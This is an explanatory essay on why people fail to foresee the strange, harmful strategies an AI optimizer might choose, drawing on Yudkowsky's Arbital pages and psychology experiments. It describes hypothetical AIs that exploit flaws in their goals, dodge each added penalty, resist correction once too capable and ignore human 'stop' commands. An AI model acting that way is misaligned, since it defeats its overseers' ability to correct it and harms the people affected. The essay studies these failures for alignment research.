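# Missing the weird alternative: why people fail to foresee an optimizer's strategies

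## The claim and its five proposed explanations

"Missing the weird alternative" is a mistake people may make when they choose a goal for an AI. They think of pleasant ways to achieve the goal, see that these would be good for everyone, and conclude that an AI with that goal would be good for everyone too. They never think of stranger ways that would achieve the goal more fully and do great harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named the mistake and proposed five psychological explanations for it, all of which he presents as conjecture.

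Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* uses as its main example a proposal to build an AI that produces smiles. The sensible thought behind the proposal is that happy people smile, so the AI will make people happy, which is good. Ordinary happiness does produce some smiles, but regular doses of heroin would produce more, and an AI able to rearrange matter could produce the most by turning everything within reach into molecular smiley faces.

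An optimizer is any process that searches among options and picks the one scoring highest on some criterion. Here the options are policies, meaning complete ways an agent could choose to act. U is the utility function, or scoring rule, that someone proposes to give the AI (in the example, the number of smiles). V is what we actually care about, which the proposer hopes U will serve. The expected option, π1, is making people happy, the pleasant policy that the proposer believes scores highest on U. The weird alternative, π0, is a policy the proposer did not think of, which scores higher than π1 on U and much lower on V.

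An optimizer for U chooses only by U, so it has no reason to choose π1 for being pleasant. If it can make smiley faces and finds that strategy, it will make them. Yudkowsky calls this situation an unforeseen maximum. The narrower psychological question is why an intelligent person would fail to think of π0, supposing it exists.

Arbital was a website that its founders planned as a successor to Wikipedia. They tried to improve explanations of mathematics and online debate. *What's up with Arbital?* reports that neither attempt worked, and that they could not find enough people willing to write good mathematical explanations. The project ended in 2017. An Arbital index lists *Missing the weird alternative* under Yudkowsky's name. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, a reading list from the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong, dates the site's articles on AI alignment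 (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want) to about 2015 to 2017. In February 2025 that team, working with MIRI, moved Arbital's public pages to LessWrong, which now hosts *Missing the weird alternative*. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains that the old site was slow and sometimes failed to load, and that Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words there. An older mirror of Arbital survives on GreaterWrong, another site for reading the forum.

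Yudkowsky hedges the page heavily, repeatedly using the word "alleged" and opening each of the first three explanations with "arguendo", a legal term for "for the sake of argument". He tells readers who doubt that the oversight would be dangerous to read Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* first, or instead. He wants to avoid Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's word for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how they came to make the mistake. The precaution is sound, because if the proposer is right, there is no oversight to explain. Whether a count of smiles has a horrible maximum depends on smiles, matter and the reach of the AI's search, not on the proposer's mind.

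He still has a practical reason to discuss the psychology. He writes on Arbital that if people find this difficulty unusually hard to see or accept, he expects it to lead sponsors of AI projects into mistakes or to block progress on alignment politically.

### The 2008 essay

The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, which is mostly about biology. He describes the brain as a search process that generates solutions its owner would rank highly. Real problems have too many possible solutions to go through, so an efficient brain never formulates most of the bad ones. Suppose a tribe expects its resources to run short. Somebody may suggest that each couple stop at one child. Nobody has to reject hopping everywhere on one leg or chewing off their own toes, because nobody thinks of these ideas. Nobody thinks of having as many children as possible and then hunting and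 eating the neighbours' children, especially the girls, either.

People go wrong when they use this machinery to forecast a different optimizer, because an option's rank depends on the process doing the ranking. In natural selection, genes for breeding to the full and eating others' daughters would quickly replace genes for voluntary restraint. Some biologists before 1966 nevertheless expected predators to limit their breeding for the good of the group, so as not to exhaust their prey. When Michael Wade later bred beetles under group selection, they turned to cannibalism. On Yudkowsky's account, the biologists had ranked the possibilities by their own preferences and predicted one near the top, which he calls "optimism in, optimism out". Such a forecast comes true only where the other optimizer happens to share the forecaster's ranking.

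He infers this explanation from the biologists' conclusion, and *Anthropomorphic Optimism* doesn't include any of their own accounts of how they reached it. The explanation is therefore weak as a diagnosis of those particular people, but the mechanism is clear enough to apply elsewhere, and the Arbital page applies it to AI.

### Options that never come to mind

Yudkowsky's leading explanation on Arbital is that people do not search among options they would dislike. He uses W for what we intuitively want, which is related to V but need not match it. Someone who asks how to get a lot of smiles is in practice looking for ways that also rank high on W. Tiling the universe with smiley faces ranks very low on W, so the person does not consider it. He compares this to someone trying to open a stuck jar, who does not think of detonating a stick of dynamite and would gain nothing by searching among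 options like that.

Yudkowsky himself raises the obvious objection that the argument seems to rule out an ability people clearly have. Chess players anticipate their opponents' best replies, even though those are the moves they least want to see. They couldn't do this if people could generate only options that they themselves prefer.

He has two answers. First, taking another agent's perspective may be a separate mental step that switches off the filter. Chess players take this step because they know they face an opponent. Somebody with warm feelings towards an imagined AI may never take it, or may take it only halfway. Second, our native ability to take perspectives may cover only some goals. People can readily imagine an opponent who wants them to lose, or an AI that hates them and wants them dead, and can work out sensible plans for either. But nobody in the environment where humans evolved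 wanted smiles for their own sake, regardless of the consequences, so people struggle to model an agent that does.

These answers save the explanation but make it harder to test. If people can switch the filter off, then anyone who foresees a nasty option must have done so, and anyone who misses one must have left it on. The account then fits every outcome unless there is some independent way to tell who took the other side's perspective. The two answers also make different predictions. If people just neglect a step, telling them to look at the problem as the AI would should be enough for them to think of the smiley faces, but if they lack the ability, the instruction should do little without training. Chess may also be a poor comparison, because its rules give both players a short list of legal moves, and the person proposing smiles has no such list.

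People can also miss an opponent's move for reasons unrelated to whether they like it. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a novice who cannot hold all of a strong chess program's possible strategies in mind, because the program plays better. Yudkowsky adds that a weaker agent can also surprise us if it searches among possibilities that humans handle badly. And we would not understand some strategies even if we saw them, just as a person in the eleventh century would not have understood a sketch of an air conditioner. But a human thought of the smiley faces, and anyone who hears the idea understands it at once. Ignorance or lack of intelligence is therefore an unlikely reason for missing them, which leaves room for an explanation based on how people search.

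Yudkowsky's next suggestion is that people do not search weird options without a deliberate effort. He calls an option weird if it violates generalizations that usually hold about policies or their consequences. The relevant generalization here is something like "most problems are not solved with tiny molecular things", rather than a rule as specific as "nobody wants smiles smaller than an inch". People have never had reason to put it into words, and it serves them well almost everywhere. Failing to search weird options becomes dangerous in combination with what he calls edge instantiation, the tendency of the top-scoring option to lie at an extreme of whatever the goal leaves free, because the maximum then tends to be an option people do not consider. If nothing in U fixes the size of a smile, for example, the way to get the most smiles is to make them very small.

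The jar example doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, because using dynamite in the kitchen is both unwelcome and bizarre. Heroin is a repugnant way to produce smiles but a familiar one, so a proposer who overlooks it seems more likely to be filtering by preference. Yudkowsky gave an example of the reverse in his reply to a proposal that an AI should seek to compress its sensory data. He suggested that the AI might build devices that encrypt simple streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. Such a device is very odd but not especially horrible, so someone who fails to think of it has probably considered only familiar kinds of solution.

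Both accounts assume that the proposer at least went looking for the best way to raise U. Yudkowsky also considers the possibility that no search took place, because the proposer took "this helps" to mean "this is best". Write E[U | π] for the score that one expects if the agent follows policy π. To show that making people happy produces smiles is to show that

E[U | π1] > E[U | doing nothing].

To show that an optimizer for U will make people happy, one needs

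E[U | π1] ≥ E[U | πk] for every other available policy πk.

The upper line compares two policies and can be established by a single good argument, whereas the lower line covers everything the AI could do. A person who does not notice this difference has no reason to look for a better πk. This fits Yudkowsky's impression that people who overlook the weird alternative seem not to have searched for one at all.

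He offers a variant in which people picture the wrong kind of agent. They may imagine an AI that makes smiles as a hobby, when it has nothing more important to do, and that wants no more of them than π1 would supply. An agent whose choices depend entirely on the expected number of smiles would not behave this way. Still, the hobbyist is not an absurd idea. On Arbital, Yudkowsky lists "mild optimization", in which an AI does not push all the way to the maximum, among the lines of research that might reduce the problem. He thinks it inadequate alone, because a policy that scores well enough on U may still be bad by V. A proposer who has a mild optimizer in mind is mistaken only if the actual AI is not one.

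### Holding on to the expected option

If someone now mentions the smiley faces, a proposer who missed them through distaste or habit only has to compare two scores. A proposer who confused helping with maximizing can see the difference from this one higher-scoring policy. All of these proposers should change their minds quickly. A proposer who pictures the AI as a hobbyist may not, because they can answer that the AI would never go so far.

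Yudkowsky observes on Arbital that people resist much more than this. He gives no counts and describes no exchanges, and he grants that ordinary pushback in argument is sometimes a very powerful force. Any resistance beyond that would need a different kind of explanation, and he offers two.

One proposed explanation is an instinct for persuasion. An employee who wants a raise does better to tell the boss that it will make the project more efficient than to say "I like money". Yudkowsky supposes that human brains have built-in support for finding arguments that a policy we like is an excellent way to achieve somebody else's goal. *Anthropomorphic Optimism* gives an evolutionary reason, which is that we descend from those who argued most persuasively that the whole tribe's interest required executing a hated rival. Since people argue better for what they honestly believe, the instinct leads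 them to believe their own arguments.

In the AI case, U is the other party's goal and π1 is the convenient plan. A policy that serves U better but suits us worse is then what Yudkowsky calls an "enemy soldier". The proposer immediately dislikes it, looks for reasons why it would be bad for U after all, and sincerely comes to believe them. Nobody in this state looks for other policies that beat π1. Yudkowsky relays a test for it, which is to ask oneself whether one instinctively dislikes, or automatically doubts, any other option proposed for meeting the stated criterion. The instinct makes sense among people, who can be persuaded. It doesn't work on natural selection, as he pointed out in 2008, because natural selection has no part that could listen to an argument. Praising π1 is just as ineffective with an optimizer that picks whatever scores highest on U.

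His remaining explanation, the "apple pie problem", is that people are attached to the goal, whereas in the persuasion account they are attached to the plan. Sometimes a person proposes that the only utility function an AI needs is some very good thing U, such as democracy, freedom or apple pie. Yudkowsky met this proposal often, and his earlier essay *Fake Utility Functions* complains about people who think they know the "amazingly simple utility function" that will make a superintelligence turn out fine. On Arbital he suggests several ways such a person might go wrong. They may feel that calling U sufficient is the highest praise for it, so disagreeing seems disloyal. They may not distinguish "U is wonderful" from "an agent that maximizes U and nothing else is beneficial", and so defend the second claim as though someone had attacked the first. Or they may hear the weird alternative as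 an argument against U, when the critic meant only that a good universe needs other things as well as apple pie.

Yudkowsky expects the apple pie problem to depend on the filters described earlier. If a person who admires freedom pictures only the ways of promoting it that also respect everything else people value, freedom will always seem sufficient, because the person doesn't notice that those other values are limiting which options come to mind.

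The persuasion account applies only when the proposer finds the plan convenient, and the apple pie account applies only when the proposer admires the goal. A proposal to maximize the number of paperclips usually meets neither condition. If these two accounts are right, people should readily accept a weird alternative when the goal is paperclips but resist one when the goal is freedom, even if the reasoning is the same.

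People may also resist a weird alternative because they have a counterargument. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training an AI to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and Yudkowsky objected with the example of the tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied, in a passage Yudkowsky reproduced in *Magical Categories*, that the recognition he had in mind would be more accurate than that of current humans, and so would certainly not be fooled by molecular pictures. He also accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason". Someone defending a favourite plan against an enemy soldier would respond this way, even claiming that the weird alternative would score badly on U, but so would someone who had noticed a real error about what U was. Telling which explanation is right requires working out how the trained recognizer would score the tiny faces.

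## The theoretical argument that the best-scoring option is often strange

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about how one recognizer would score a tiny smiley face. The more general theoretical argument is that for most simple goals, some strange option, not necessarily a smiley face, will outscore the pleasant ones.

Arbital states the problem with two sets of policies. ΠN contains the policies that the programmer considers. ΠM contains the policies that the AI searches, which include π1 and others that the programmer never thought of. An unforeseen maximum occurs when

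argmax over πi in ΠN of E[U | πi] = π1,

argmax over πk in ΠM of E[U | πk] = π0,

E[V | π0] ≪ E[V | π1].

Here "argmax" means the policy with the highest expected score, and ≪ means "is much less than". Together the three lines mean that π0 is a weird alternative and that the AI will choose it. The programmer may have scored every policy in ΠN correctly, on both U and V, and been wrong only in assuming that the highest-scoring policy in ΠN is also the highest-scoring policy in ΠM.

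Some invented scores for the smile proposal show how this can happen.

| Policy | In ΠN? | U (smiles) | V (our values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people jokes | Yes | 20 | 10 |
| Make people happy (π1) | Yes | 100 | 80 |
| Give people regular doses of heroin | No | 300 | −60 |
| Fix people's facial muscles in a smile | No | 1,000 | −80 |
| Turn everything within reach into molecular smiley faces (π0) | No | 1,000,000,000 | −100 |

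U and V give the same ranking for the two policies the programmer considered, so U looks like a good substitute for V. But among all five policies, the one with the highest U has the lowest V. Ruling out the smiley faces would not fix the proposal, because the optimizer would next choose the facial-muscle policy and, if that were ruled out too, the heroin policy, before it reached π1.

Testing the AI first may not reveal the problem. Arbital's *Context disaster* describes an AI whose goal is to make people smile. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by doing its work well, so its programmers see nothing wrong. When it becomes more capable, it can also give people heroin or make smiley faces, and it chooses these options because they score higher on the same goal.

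### Why the maximum tends to be extreme

The three lines define an unforeseen maximum but do not show that such maxima are common. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky (2016) hypothesizes that edge instantiation affects most goals we might write down or teach, which is a reason to expect unforeseen maxima to be common.

Suppose the AI has one kilogram of matter to make into smiley faces. If each face weighs a gram, it can make a thousand. If each weighs a microgram, it can make a billion. Once the matter runs out, the only way to get more faces is to make them smaller, so the best face is the smallest object that still counts as one. A smile on a living person uses far more matter.

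Yudkowsky credits the general rule to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The rule applies to more than size. Maximizing human safety, for instance, would reduce human freedom to zero. This claim is stronger than saying that the word "smile" is vague. An AI that picked at random from everything that counts as a smile would sometimes pick an ordinary one, whereas an AI that maximizes the number of smiles has a consistent reason to choose extreme cases.

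The rule is only a tendency. The goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees does not push the temperature to an extreme, because the best value lies in the middle, although everything else about the house is still free to vary. Some extremes are also harmless, as tiny paperclips would be if nobody cared how large a paperclip is. An extreme does harm only if V depends on something that U leaves out. Yudkowsky therefore assumes that human values are complex, because if we could write them down in full, the most extreme policy would be the best one. He also assumes that an AI does not come to care about what we meant just by being a powerful optimizer.

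The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already named the bad result "perverse instantiation" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 12* (2014), explains it as an AI doing what you ask when the way that best satisfies the request turns out to be unforeseen and destructive. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins, and one told to make us happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. Bostrom's term describes the outcome but doesn't explain why the designers missed it. John Danaher suggested a reason in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. People's "natural biases and filters" may lead them to imagine an AI telling jokes to make them smile, but a superintelligent AI may lack those filters. This is close to Yudkowsky's leading explanation.

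### Picking the largest errors

Even if U leaves out nothing in particular, it may contain mistakes, and an optimizer tends to find them. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes this as a combination of two older ideas. The first is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write more lines whether or not they were useful. The second is the optimizer's curse, which comes from decision analysis. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies what happens when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate.

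Suppose a set of options all have the same true value, and each option's score is that value plus an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any single score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest-scoring option is always the one with the largest upward error. That error averages about 1.5 among 10 options, 3.2 among 1,000 and 4.9 among a million, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). A wider search therefore overestimates the value of the highest-scoring option by more, even though the individual scores are no less accurate.

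The chooser in this example is disappointed but not harmed, because all the options are equally good. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation gives an average disappointment of 0.85 for three equal options. When the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, it falls to 0.54, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

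The curse becomes dangerous when the estimates for bad options have larger errors. In an example from Arbital, five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2, and five are worth −$20 each, with a standard deviation of $100. The largest of five standard normal errors averages 1.16, according to a table from the University of Washington, so the best-looking good action will appear to be worth about $12 on average, and the best-looking bad action about $96. Roughly nine times in ten, a bad action will have the highest estimate. U plausibly has large errors of this kind on weird alternatives, since whoever wrote or trained it probably had ordinary cases in mind.

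*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* sets out a remedy for the curse. The chooser combines each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are, which marks down high but uncertain estimates the most. In the example above, this would favour the $10 actions. The remedy depends on knowing how uncertain each estimate is, though, and Arbital points out that a wide enough search will also find any flaws in the prior or in the estimates of uncertainty.

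It is less clear how bad the result will be. Scott Garrabrant observed that if U and V follow a joint normal distribution and are positively correlated, picking the highest U is the best way to get a high V and will probably succeed. For example, if U is V plus an independent error, and both are normal with the same spread, then on average half of the winner's lead in U over the average option is also a lead in V. More searching still brings more V, but less than the score suggests. According to Arbital, nobody had yet written out convincingly the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. The statistics alone are a reason to expect disappointment, but there is reason to expect disaster only if there are also policies like the smiley faces, where U is enormous and V is very low.

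### Forbidding the bad option

Forbidding a weird alternative once someone has pointed it out can lead the optimizer to a similar one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of a team whose AI has the goal of human happiness. At first the AI organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers add computing power, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin. The AI gets slightly smarter and plans to give people cocaine instead. They penalize every drug on the official schedule, and it considers inventing one that isn't listed.

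With some work, the programmers define a category for the AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug. The AI then plans to build a separate machine to do it. When they extend the category to machines, it plans to pay humans. When they extend it to humans, while trying to exempt the acceptable parts of psychiatric hospital care, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. They penalize that too, and the AI goes back to the garbage. The fix seems to work until the AI is too capable for anyone to edit if it resists. It then finds that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

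In the story, the programmers catch every plan except the last before the AI acts, which is a generous assumption. Each penalty works on the options available at the time. When the options expand, the new best-scoring option is very similar to the old one, changed just enough to avoid the penalty.

Arbital gives three preconditions for this pattern. First, the AI must choose actions for their consequences, or run some other search in which whatever favoured the blocked option also favours its neighbours. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to be sure they have described all the relevant neighbours. Third, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want in that domain. Chess is very complicated, but it does not meet the third condition, because programmers can define a win exactly and so do not need endless patches to specify which final positions are good.

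A person who missed heroin will probably miss some of its substitutes. Hearing about heroin adds one policy to ΠN but does not change the distaste or habit that kept heroin out. The person then writes a penalty based on that example, so the next winner will be something the penalty does not describe. They may well guess cocaine, which is in the same familiar category. The advertising campaign is harder to guess, because it has a similar effect on happiness but otherwise has little in common with an injection.

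Ordinary language makes the patch look easier than it is. Arbital points out that "poisonous" is one word, while the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape. "Make people happy, but not in a weird, bad way" may sound simple for the same reason.

None of this applies to tic-tac-toe, because a programmer can check every square instead of relying on the ones that come to mind. A programmer who forbids the centre square can go through the other eight and confirm that none of them is strategically almost the same as the centre.

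### Objections to the argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with most of this in comments on Arbital but saw it as an argument against designing an AI to pursue an explicit and directly defined goal. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximizes X and rules out some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because that "looks totally doomed". He expected reasonable people to explore designs that could work, or that fail for subtle reasons.

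Yudkowsky suggested that his underlying disagreement with Christiano was about whether advanced AIs will choose actions by their consequences or maximize anything over a rich space of options. Yudkowsky thought they would. Christiano had proposed "approval agents", which take the actions they expect a human overseer to approve of, and Yudkowsky bet that a more complete version of the design would also maximize something. He offered to edit the page to say that the problem arises when AIs choose in this way in rich domains and nobody can write the values down exactly. Whether the problem arises therefore depends on the design. If Christiano is right about what people will build, those who miss weird alternatives will mostly be people whose designs would have failed anyway.

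Existing systems give some reason to doubt that the condition holds. Machine learning adjusts a network step by step towards higher scores and usually stops at something good enough, which may not be the maximum. The finished system then tends to repeat what worked in training. A robot that learned to pick red apples may go on looking for red things in an orchard of green ones, but this failure is not a clever way of raising U. Users also rarely want to pay for a search that continues until it finds the best answer. And if a system tried a mildly harmful strategy on the way to an extreme one, its operators would probably shut it down.

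Yudkowsky's partial reply is that moderate goals do not guarantee moderate behaviour. Suppose an AI must fill a cauldron and scores 1 for at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. More water earns nothing, but the AI can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron. Suppose instead that it accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the workshop also meets that threshold, and the AI may choose to do so if any stage of its planning optimizes something, such as by minimizing disk use. Whether a trained network contains such a stage is an empirical question. But an AI can do harm without reaching the maximum. In the table above, heroin scores far below the smiley faces but still higher than π1.

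Another objection is that U may no longer be so hard to get right. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) pointed out that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what he intended, even when his literal words meant something else. He argued that developers would soon be able to ask such a model whether any outcome was good and use the answers as an explicit value function, about as reliable as an average person's judgement. According to Barnett, MIRI had treated writing down human values as a hard problem in its own right, with edge instantiation as one of the main difficulties. As evidence, he quoted a 2017 talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares called Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a workshop when told to fill a cauldron, a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. Barnett did not claim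 that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AIs not to understand them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting the right thing into its preferences, and that the complexity of human values made this harder because there was more to get in. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. He admitted that MIRI had not foreseen GPT-4 and had not worded its older explanations with such a system in mind. Barnett answered that he meant an explicit function that people could use, which is more than an AI's private understanding.

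This exchange does not address what would happen if a powerful optimizer searched for whatever the language model rated highest, which is the most important question for the weird alternative. The model's ratings would then be U. They might be accurate for every outcome that people normally ask about and still be badly wrong about some strange input, and Goodhart's curse gives a reason to expect the search to find that input. One participant joked that the Earth would get converted to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a string known for making earlier language models behave erratically. Hibbard's recognizer has the same problem, because its accuracy on ordinary smiles does not determine which object it scores highest.

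Barnett's evidence comes from ordinary requests. A year later, he stood by the argument but regretted the careless wording, and he restated his main point as a claim about current language models, which usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. LessWrong posts were still citing his essay in 2025, including *Foom & Doom 2: Technical alignment is hard*. One reviewer thought the essay extremely important but judged that the discussion had essentially failed to make progress.

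Barnett's point could still help a proposer who has missed a weird alternative, because a language model can tell them that molecular smiley faces would be a bad outcome. But the model can judge only the options it receives or produces, so somebody still has to think of the smiley faces or get the model to look for them.

### Design responses and their limits

Arbital lists several ways to reduce the problem. One is to keep the AI within conservative boundaries around goals and strategies that people have approved, instead of letting it search everything except a list of forbidden options. The AI then can't use a policy that nobody thought of, which a list of forbidden options would allow. The weakness is that, according to Arbital, an optimizer can be expected to find any flaw in the definition of "conservative".

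The AI could also have a task of limited scope. U would then need to capture only the part of V that matters for the task, and the AI could search fewer policies. Arbital claims only that this might reduce unforeseen maxima, not eliminate them. Milder optimization would put less pressure on errors in U, but any loophole in the definition of "mild" could restore that pressure. A comment on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* adds that mildness weakens the bias behind the optimizer's curse without removing it.

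Finally, the AI could learn its goal and treat U as an uncertain estimate of what people want. Arbital warns that a large, complicated learned goal may still have its maximum somewhere nobody foresaw. In its example, an AI's formal target is a definition of human values in terms of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats human behaviour as evidence about the target, so it listens when people warn it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out that the definition, as written, favours giving people heroin. Since it is no longer uncertain, it learns nothing when people shout "stop!" The programmers could make the AI so uncertain that it never underestimates the danger, but Arbital suspects that such an AI would never act.

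## Experiments on which options people think of

Arbital cites no experiments for any of the five explanations. Psychologists have studied option generation, the mental step in which people come up with possible actions before comparing them, but most research on decisions skips it. In *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) point out that experimenters usually give people a set of buttons, objects or solutions to choose from, whereas someone who has just missed a train has to think up ways to spend the wait. They define an option as a mental representation of a candidate for goal-directed action. By this definition, turning matter into smiley faces may be possible for an AI without being an option in the mind of the person who proposed the goal.

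The experiments closest to Yudkowsky's subject deal with distaste, unfamiliarity and settling on an early answer. Their participants planned dinners, thought about stranded drivers or played chess, and none of them chose a goal for an AI. The experimenters also didn't measure how people react when somebody else names a higher-scoring option. The persuasion and apple pie accounts start from that situation, so the results provide little evidence about them.

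### Immoral and improbable acts

Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, asked people recruited online whether various events were possible. Phillips (2017) explains that the 144 events in the studies were of five kinds: ordinary, improbable, physically impossible, immoral and irrational. If Josh's car breaks down near a busy intersection on the way to the airport, for example, it would be ordinary for him to hail a taxi, improbable to fix the car by banging on it, physically impossible to teleport to the airport, immoral to sneak onto public transport, and irrational to sell the car in exchange for a ride. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half had time to think.

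People with time to think rarely called the immoral acts impossible. In *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (2017), Phillips reports that people in a hurry did so almost 40% of the time. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives higher figures of a quarter for people with time to reflect and as many as half for people without it. Hurrying had a weaker effect on judgments of irrational acts and made no real difference to judgments of ordinary ones. In an essay that Big Think republished, Phillips adds that hurrying did not make people more likely to call an act impossible if it was improbable but not immoral, such as persuading the airport to delay the flight.

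This fits Yudkowsky's explanation based on distaste better than the one based on weirdness. But the improbable acts were not very weird. Persuading an airport to hold a plane is unlikely to work, but it involves familiar people doing familiar things. The experimenters also supplied every act, so the results show that people can call an act impossible for a second after reading about it, not that they would fail to think of it.

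Another of Phillips's experiments is closer to the task of predicting an optimizer's strategies. Participants read about a person who needed $1,000 at short notice, listed at least five things the person could do, and then rated how moral each would be. They rarely suggested anything immoral, and did so only after working through other ideas. They were thinking about somebody else's options, so their answers don't just reflect what they would do themselves. Still, some may have thought of robbery early and preferred not to write it down for a researcher. They also had good reason to expect a stranger to avoid crime, but someone who proposes an AI that maximizes smiles has no such reason to expect it to avoid giving people heroin.

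In *The moral landscape of war*, Watkins and Brandt (2019) repeated the timed experiment as a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the design before the researchers collect their data. They found the same effect, and its size depended on how immoral the act was (such as killing a person or torturing a child). They also set some of the stories in wartime, when soldiers are allowed to kill enemy combatants, but this did not change participants' quick judgements as the researchers had expected. Perhaps people cannot easily swap their usual moral filter for one that suits the setting, or perhaps the participants did not personally accept the rules of war.

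### Usual and good at once

Distaste and unfamiliarity may together keep an option from coming to mind. Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, asked 100 people for the first number that came to mind for everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. A separate group of 100 estimated either the average amount or the ideal amount. For television, the estimated average was 3.4 hours, the ideal was 1.6, and the first number to come to mind was 2.9. The first number lay between the average and the ideal for 26 of the 40 quantities, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Both averages and ideals helped predict the answers, though averages mattered more.

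One of the exceptions was the number of drinks a "frat bro" has in a weekend. People put the average at 11 and the ideal at 7, but the first number that came to mind was about 16, probably because of a stereotype. If so, people can easily think of a bad extreme when it is already familiar from their culture, which may be why a hateful AI is easier to imagine than one that makes tiny smiley faces.

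To find out how the two influences combine, Bear and colleagues invented a hobby called "flubbing". They showed 400 participants how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed that week, with a health grade for each amount. The first number that came to participants' minds averaged 60 minutes when more flubbing was healthier and 34 when less was healthier. Their estimates of the average amount differed much less, at 49 and 41 minutes.

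The researchers compared two formulas for the chance that an amount x comes to mind. One adds how common x is to how good it is, with a weight on each. The other multiplies them:

chance of thinking of x = (how common x is) × (how good x is) + a small constant.

Whether the two qualities are added or multiplied matters most for options that have only one of them. Suppose each is scored from 0 to 1. An option that scores 0.5 on both has a sum of 1 and a product of 0.25. A common but nasty option might score 0.8 and 0.05, for a sum of 0.85 and a product of 0.04. It would come to mind almost as often as the middling option under addition, but only about a sixth as often under multiplication. Multiplication fitted the answers much better. In the fitted formula, the least healthy amounts had about a twentieth of the weight of equally common healthy ones.

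If the same formula holds for policies, Yudkowsky's explanations based on distaste and weirdness are compatible, because being very bad or very unusual would each be enough to keep an option out of mind. Heroin would be hard to think of because it is bad, the encrypting device because it is odd, and the molecular smiley faces for both reasons. But this extrapolates a long way from a result about minutes spent on a hobby. Bear and colleagues did test whether goodness in particular moved the answers, rather than any extra information. In a follow-up with 101 people, health descriptions moved the answers more than irrelevant facts about altitude did, although the difference was only just statistically significant. However, the participants were not trying to achieve anything, whereas someone looking for ways to produce smiles has a goal, which might direct the search.

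### Searching with a goal in mind

Nine experiments with 3,972 people suggest that having a goal directs the search for options less than one might hope. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that the mind stores a "cached value" for each action, a rough average of how good it has been in the past. Looking up this value takes almost no effort, so the mind uses it to suggest a few candidates, then works out which one best suits the present situation. For example, a host may think of steak for dinner because it is usually good, then reject it after remembering that the guest is vegetarian.

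In one experiment, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was chewy, moist or full of seeds. They chose a dinner and then listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had quickly rejected. They rated 66% of these foods above the midpoint for how much they generally liked them, but only 49% for how well the foods suited the restrictions. The dinners they chose suited the restrictions much better, with 85% rated above the midpoint.

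The same thing happened when 90 people planned a meal that they would not eat themselves, for a friend who was on crutches and had an allergy and several dislikes. General liking for a dish was more than three times as strong a predictor of whether it came to mind as its suitability for the friend, but suitability decided which dish they picked. A proposer who came up with options this way would be unlikely to think of smiley faces alone, however well they scored on U.

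People tend to eat what they like, so familiarity could also explain these results. Morris and colleagues therefore asked another 105 people how often they ate each food. Liking predicted which foods came to mind nearly three times as strongly as frequency did. This again points towards preference, but the listed foods were presumably all ordinary, so the experiment could not show how people treat a bizarre option.

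Food preferences build up over a lifetime, so the researchers gave people new preferences that could be controlled. Participants learned that each month of the year was worth between 1 and 12 points, and later had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet. The researchers told them the points no longer mattered, but months that had been worth more still came to mind more often. The effect was small. In the first version, with 324 people, each extra point raised the odds of thinking of a month by about 3%. The months worth the least also came to mind somewhat more than middling ones. When the months lost people points instead of earning them points, the researchers found no clear effect.

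These experiments suggest how people search for options that serve a goal they do not share, because the alphabet task had nothing to do with the values they had learned. Those values biased which options people thought of but did not rule any out. The bias may well be stronger for real values, as the food experiments suggest. Even so, about one in eight of the foods people thought of in the dental experiment fell below the midpoint for liking, and a strict filter would have excluded all of these.

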